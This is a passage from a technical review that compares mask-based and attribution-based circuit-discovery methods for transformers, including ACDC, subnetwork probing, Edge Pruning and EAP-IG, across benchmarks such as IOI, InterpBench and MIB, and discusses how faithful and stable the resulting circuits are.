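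KL divergence should keep these heads in the circuit, since removing them makes the circuit's predictions differ from the model's. But ACDC found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained many heads absent from the hand-found circuit. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, had more success ranking heads by the size of their contribution, whether it helped or hindered the answer.

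Both methods can also miss redundant components. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer model in which two heads each output 1 and the next component acts as an OR gate. It computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off. When ACDC removes the first head, nothing changes, so it leaves that head out. Removing the second would then change the answer, so ACDC keeps it. SP has a similar difficulty because one head gives the same predictions as two and incurs a smaller penalty. Each method found only one of the two heads, and SP also added some unnecessary nodes. The IOI circuit also has backup heads, which Hsu and colleagues say other algorithms struggle to find.

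Conmy and colleagues also studied induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A earlier in the text predicts B when A appears again. They used a two-layer model with 305 edges. There was no agreed reference circuit, so they compared how well circuits of different sizes predicted the repeated word. ACDC did slightly better above 20 edges, though its result depended on the order in which it tried the heads within a layer. SP doesn't depend on this order, but counting edges disadvantages it more in such a small model.

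They then repeated the search on a model they had reset by shuffling parts of its trained attention matrices, rather than by drawing new random weights. The shuffling destroyed the model's ability to do induction but kept its activations at roughly their usual size. The search still tried to match the original model's predictions. SP partly succeeded when it used zeros, and less so with corrupted activations, which suggests that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. The probing studies raised the same concern, and removing the classification head doesn't resolve it.

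### How later researchers read the results

Conmy and colleagues wrote that they could not draw a general conclusion about which method was best, because results varied between tasks and the comparison involved many design choices, to which both methods were very sensitive. Later researchers cited the comparison with more confidence, some as evidence that ACDC was better and others as evidence that subnetwork probing was.

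In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues left SP out of their experiments because, they said, Conmy and colleagues had found it much worse than ACDC. Hsu and colleagues also left out pruning methods, partly on the grounds that ACDC had outperformed them. But SP was much worse only in the results where activations were replaced with zeros. With corrupted activations, which Bhaskar and colleagues used, the published gap is about 0.05 with KL divergence, and SP sometimes does better than ACDC with the task score.

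Atkinson and Prakash (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes on the website of David Bau's interpretability lab. They call ACDC's results relatively poor, especially compared with SP's, and give average AUCs of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for SP, figures that come from an earlier version of the paper. But they credit ACDC with avoiding the false circuits that SP found in the reset model.

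In the final version, which method ranks higher depends on which scores are averaged. Across the three edge scores with KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC averages 0.90 and SP 0.86. Adding the five scores from searches that optimised the task score, including those for the two compiled models, lowers the averages to 0.70 for ACDC and 0.72 for SP.

### Models whose circuits are known

A fairer test needs models whose circuits don't depend on human judgement. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built such models by starting from small programs that Tracr had compiled into transformers. The circuits of the compiled models are known, but most of their weights are zero, so they are a poor imitation of ordinary networks. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to implement the same circuits, using two kinds of swap:

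- They replaced a circuit component's activation with its value from another input, did the same to the matching component in the compiled model, and trained the new model to give the same output.
- They replaced the activation of a component outside the circuit, and trained the new model to leave its output unchanged.

The comparison used 16 of these models, with tasks such as detecting spam keywords and removing repeated words. Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC, node SP, and edge SP, which learns a mask for each edge instead of each node. They scored all the methods by edge AUC and again gave node SP every edge between its chosen nodes. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

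| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC against node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| ACDC against edge SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge SP against node SP | 0.016 | 0.65 |

ACDC clearly beats node SP, and Gupta and colleagues class the effect as large. Its advantage over edge SP falls below their threshold for a small effect, so giving SP a mask for each edge removes most of its disadvantage. These models have at most four heads per layer, so the extra edges assigned to node SP are likely to hurt its results far more than they did in GPT-2 Small.

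The p-value of 0.028 looks surprisingly low for an effect so close to 0.5. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but with 16 scores per method, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect of 0.54. Their p-values fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model, so ACDC probably beat edge SP fairly consistently but by small margins. This was one of ten comparisons between five methods. After a standard correction for ten tests, the edge SP result would no longer be significant, but the node SP result still would be.

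Gupta and colleagues describe edge SP as a close third. They found no significant difference (p = 0.31) between it and the second-placed method, an improved form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge. In their conclusion, they call ACDC substantially better than both forms of SP, which overstates its advantage over edge SP.

They suggest that SP may have performed poorly because the models' gradients were very small, possibly because the models were trained until they were perfect on both kinds of swap. ACDC doesn't use gradients. But edge SP relies on them just as node SP does and came close to ACDC, so small gradients are unlikely to be the main reason for node SP's poor result.

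The benchmark is also limited because its models are tiny and each performs a single task. Training made the components outside the circuit irrelevant only when their activations are swapped for those from another input. Some of these components still affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead. Both forms of SP recovered the circuit better than ACDC on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

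## Do masks over connections or features work better?

Giving subnetwork probing a mask for each edge removed most of its disadvantage against ACDC on small models with known circuits. Researchers have since scaled edge masks to a model with 13 billion parameters. Others still mask nodes, but much smaller ones, down to single neurons or learned features. Both kinds of mask often find smaller circuits than rival methods, but it is less clear that these are the circuits the model uses.

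### A mask for every edge

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, keeps the model frozen and gives each edge its own hard concrete mask. If component i reads from earlier components j, its input is

Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ × aⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × aⱼ′ ]

where zⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge from j to i, aⱼ is the output of j in the masked model, and aⱼ′ is its corrupted activation. Node SP uses the same kind of blend, but with one mask per component, so all later components receive the same version of its output. With edge masks, one later head can receive the normal output while another receives the corrupted one.

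Masking edges takes a lot of memory. A transformer normally keeps only a running total of its components' outputs, called the residual stream. With edge masks, each component needs a different combination of the earlier outputs, so Edge Pruning has to store them all separately and combine them for each component.

Pruning with edge masks alone also tended to stall while the circuit was still large. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a mask for each node and kept an edge only if its own mask and its source node's mask were both on. Switching off one node removes all its outgoing edges at once.

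They also replaced the fixed penalty weight with a target share of edges to remove, t. If s is the share removed so far, the penalty is λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)². Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, so that the penalty grows while too many edges remain. On GPT-2, t rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps.

The AutoCircuit library has a simpler form of edge SP. By default, it runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores the normal activations on as few edges as possible, though it can also start from the normal prompt and corrupt as many edges as possible. If the user sets a circuit size k, the penalty depends on max(0, n − k), where n is the sum of the masks, so it disappears once n is at or below k. The library outputs a ranking of edges, from which the user can take circuits of different sizes.

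The library's page on *Subnetwork probing* calls the hard concrete function "often critical for strong performance". A plain sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so every edge carries a mix of both activations during training. Rounding the masks afterwards can therefore change what the circuit does.

### Scoring edges from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges without any training. Each score estimates how much the output would change if the edge carried its corrupted activation. EAP calculates it by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. One gradient computation gives a score for every edge, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

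Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that scoring edges independently may not predict the effect of removing several together. The OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built is a simple case. It adds the outputs of two heads and caps the total at 1. Both heads normally output 1, so a small change to either doesn't change the capped total. Both gradients are therefore zero and EAP discards both heads, whereas SP kept one.

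A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal inputs. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each head therefore scores 0.5, and both stay in the circuit. On this example, EAP-IG recovers more of the mechanism than a learned mask does.

### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

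Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Small, using a version of the IOI task with 30 sentence templates. Edge Pruning matched the model as closely with 98.8% of the edges removed as ACDC did with 96.8% removed, so ACDC's circuit had about 2.65 times as many edges. The next table compares circuits with 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
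| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC circuit does worse than guessing at this size. The differences were smaller on easier tasks, including IOI with a single template.

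The advantage also nearly disappears under a different measure. When Bhaskar and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the nodes of the hand-found circuits, Edge Pruning had an AUC of 0.826 on IOI, compared with 0.811 for ACDC, and 0.925 on Greater-Than, compared with 0.960. The earlier comparison of SP with ACDC relied mostly on this kind of agreement, so it may have missed the strengths of learned masks.

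Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges and is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", either from an instruction alone or with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
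| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The circuits are about as accurate as the model, but they gave the same answer as the model only 90% and 91% of the time on the kind of prompt used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit with over a thousand edges is still hard to interpret.

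### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested many methods on the same tasks. They define a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that the circuit recovers, measured from a baseline with everything ablated. Their circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between this share and 1 across circuits of all sizes, so 0 is best. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and used AUC to score how well methods recovered its edges.

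The only mask method they ran was uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns a mask over edges.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUC: known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
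| Patching each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask optimisation are the best ways to locate circuits, with the input version of EAP-IG best on average. Their evidence for masks is limited to the few results above, because UGS needed too much memory for the larger models. UGS's weak multiple-choice result may be partly due to the small training set, which has only 110 questions, compared with 10,000 for IOI.

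CMD also gives little weight to very small circuits, since those with up to 5% of the edges cover only a twentieth of the range it averages over. Edge Pruning's largest advantage on IOI was at 1 to 3% of the edges, so the benchmark doesn't contradict the earlier result.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition held later in 2025 on the same benchmark. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks. This gave CMDs of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 on the three tasks in the table, much better than UGS on multiple choice. Averaging the resulting scores with those of three attribution methods lowered the multiple-choice figure to 0.04. The combination also did best on the benchmark's other measure, which is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer. The published results don't include Edge Pruning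 without the EAP-IG starting values, so it is unclear how much those values contributed.

### Masks over smaller nodes

Node methods did poorly on the benchmark, probably because keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. This matters much less in a model with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI, setting up to 99.9% of the weights to zero. They then searched for circuits with node masks similar to those of Cao and colleagues. Each node was very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head.

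The researchers used 20 tasks, each requiring a choice between two continuations of Python code, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, fixing the removed nodes at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough for the researchers to explain each step.

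Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with learned masks than with gradient attribution at every loss they tried. But they tuned the mask training separately for each combination of model and task, with 256 runs each, and the early runs were generally poor. They rounded each mask during training and used an approximate gradient, much as Mallya and colleagues had done. They also tried hard concrete masks but couldn't improve on their own method, so the preference for hard concrete in AutoCircuit doesn't apply everywhere.

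Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, instead applied fine-grained node masks to existing models. They trained masks for whole blocks, attention heads and individual neurons together, and switching off a block also switches off everything inside it. The method needs only 55,465 masks on GPT-2.

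| IOI on GPT-2 | Edge Pruning | Multi-granular node pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads removed | 43% | 76% |
| MLP blocks removed | 0% | 50% |
| KL divergence from the model | 0.169 | 0.466 |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Running time | 46 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Memory | 33.4 GB | 6.3 GB |

The node masks are faster and remove far more components, but the subnetworks they leave make predictions further from the full model's. This may be partly because Haider and colleagues' loss rewards correct answers as well as low KL divergence. Counting nodes also favours their method, because Edge Pruning keeps a node if any useful connection through it survives. Node masks can't show which remaining nodes exchange information.

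### Masks over learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these by expressing a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) placed four autoencoders at intervals along the residual stream and learned masks over their features, using continuous sparsification to choose which to keep.

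On every task they tried, their masks recovered more of the model's performance with fewer features than integrated gradients did. One task was to predict the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary, or an error if the name is missing. On this task, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the model's performance. The masks picked out features that detect repeated words, so the researchers tried a dictionary in which the requested name appeared as a value instead of a key. The correct output was an error, but the model gave that a probability of only 8% and gave a number 66%.

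A reader on the forum where the work appeared asked why masks had done so well when the similar SP baseline had only roughly matched ACDC. The reader suggested that SP had been at a disadvantage because it pruned nodes while ACDC pruned edges, or that features might suit masks particularly well. The researchers replied that the earlier comparison had measured overlap with hand-found circuits, while theirs measured faithfulness and completeness. They thought features probably explained most of the difference, but hadn't tested the same masks on neurons.

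Other results give more support to the explanation that the studies used different measures. Edge Pruning, which doesn't use features, clearly beat ACDC on faithfulness but roughly tied with it on overlap. Gao and colleagues' masks also beat attribution without using autoencoders, although their models were unusually sparse. The node scores in the earlier study show that the mismatch between nodes and edges explained little of ACDC's lead.

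### Masks over weights and edges together

DiscoGP learns masks for individual weights and for edges at the same time. Its loss has three parts: the circuit should give the right outputs, it should be small, and whatever lies outside it should do no better than guessing. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied it to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. These models output vectors, so they again needed a classification head. The table gives accuracy on new recordings.

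| Task | Model | Frozen model with trained head | DiscoGP circuit | Circuit in a random model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vowels | HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Consonants | HuBERT | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| Consonants | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Keywords | HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Keywords | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% |

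Wei and colleagues argue that the circuits reflect what the models learned in pretraining, because circuits in random models usually score lower. Replacing the trained head with a fixed random one made little difference, so the head isn't responsible for the results. But masks over a random Wav2Vec 2.0 identified vowels much better than the pretrained model with a trained head, so a search this flexible can clearly produce most of a vowel classifier by itself. Wei and colleagues also suggest that the extra training may partly explain why their circuits often outperform the full model.

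Adding edge masks to weight masks didn't help consistently. It raised HuBERT's accuracy on vowels from 84.9% to 89.2%, but lowered it on consonants from 83.4% to 79.4%.

Haider and colleagues also ran DiscoGP on the IOI task in GPT-2. Its circuit chose the correct name 93% of the time, but the circuit's KL divergence from the model was 6.7, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros, so the comparison isn't exact, but the circuit clearly got the right answers without behaving like the model.

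### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several different circuits may match the model closely, like the two one-head circuits in the OR gate. A mask can therefore keep one of these circuits while the full model uses another, or both.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The resulting circuits were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but contained different edges. The number of edges two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for IOI and Greater-Than, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for a task about gendered pronouns. For circuits of equal size, a ratio of 0.5 means that they share two-thirds of their edges, and 0.7 means about 82%. Random circuits of this size would share only a few percent. Edge Pruning therefore finds much of the same circuit each time, but a sizeable part depends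 on the starting point.

This makes the CodeLlama comparison harder to interpret. The two circuits shared 63% of the smaller one's edges. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the shared part to a common mechanism and suggest that the rest reflects additional components. But on the pronoun task, two runs with identical prompts produced circuits that overlapped about as much. Without repeated runs on CodeLlama, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

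Other studies report more stable results from less demanding tests. Haider and colleagues found that five random starts on Llama 3.2-1B kept largely the same attention heads and similar proportions of each layer, but heads are much coarser than edges. Caples and colleagues trained ten masks with different penalties and found that the smaller circuits were nearly always contained in the larger ones, but they did not vary the random seed. Gradient scores can also be unstable. Arad and colleagues describe a team that found some edges helped the correct answer in one sample of a task and hurt it in another.

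One way to answer the objection is to remove the circuit from the full model and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the model must have another way to produce it. Gao and colleagues found that deleting their circuits severely damaged performance, and in Gemma 9B, removing the whole circuit for subject-verb agreement reduced the model to chance. These results show that the circuits contain something necessary, but not that every part is necessary. If a behaviour requires component A together with either B or C, removing a circuit made of A and B would stop the behaviour, even if the model normally relied on C.

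Bhaskar and colleagues instead removed edges one at a time, from both the circuit and the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not at all to the model, perhaps because the circuit had lost the model's backup components. They recommend checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit against the full model.

Researchers also disagree about which replacement for the removed parts makes a false circuit less likely. Haider and colleagues argue that zeros or average activations may let the mask learn a new solution, while corrupted activations counter this with misleading information. Gao and colleagues found that corrupted activations made good scores easier to obtain, but the resulting circuits left out parts of the mechanism. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a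 string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so the corrupted prompt still supplies the correct name, and the search can discard the part of the model that copies it.
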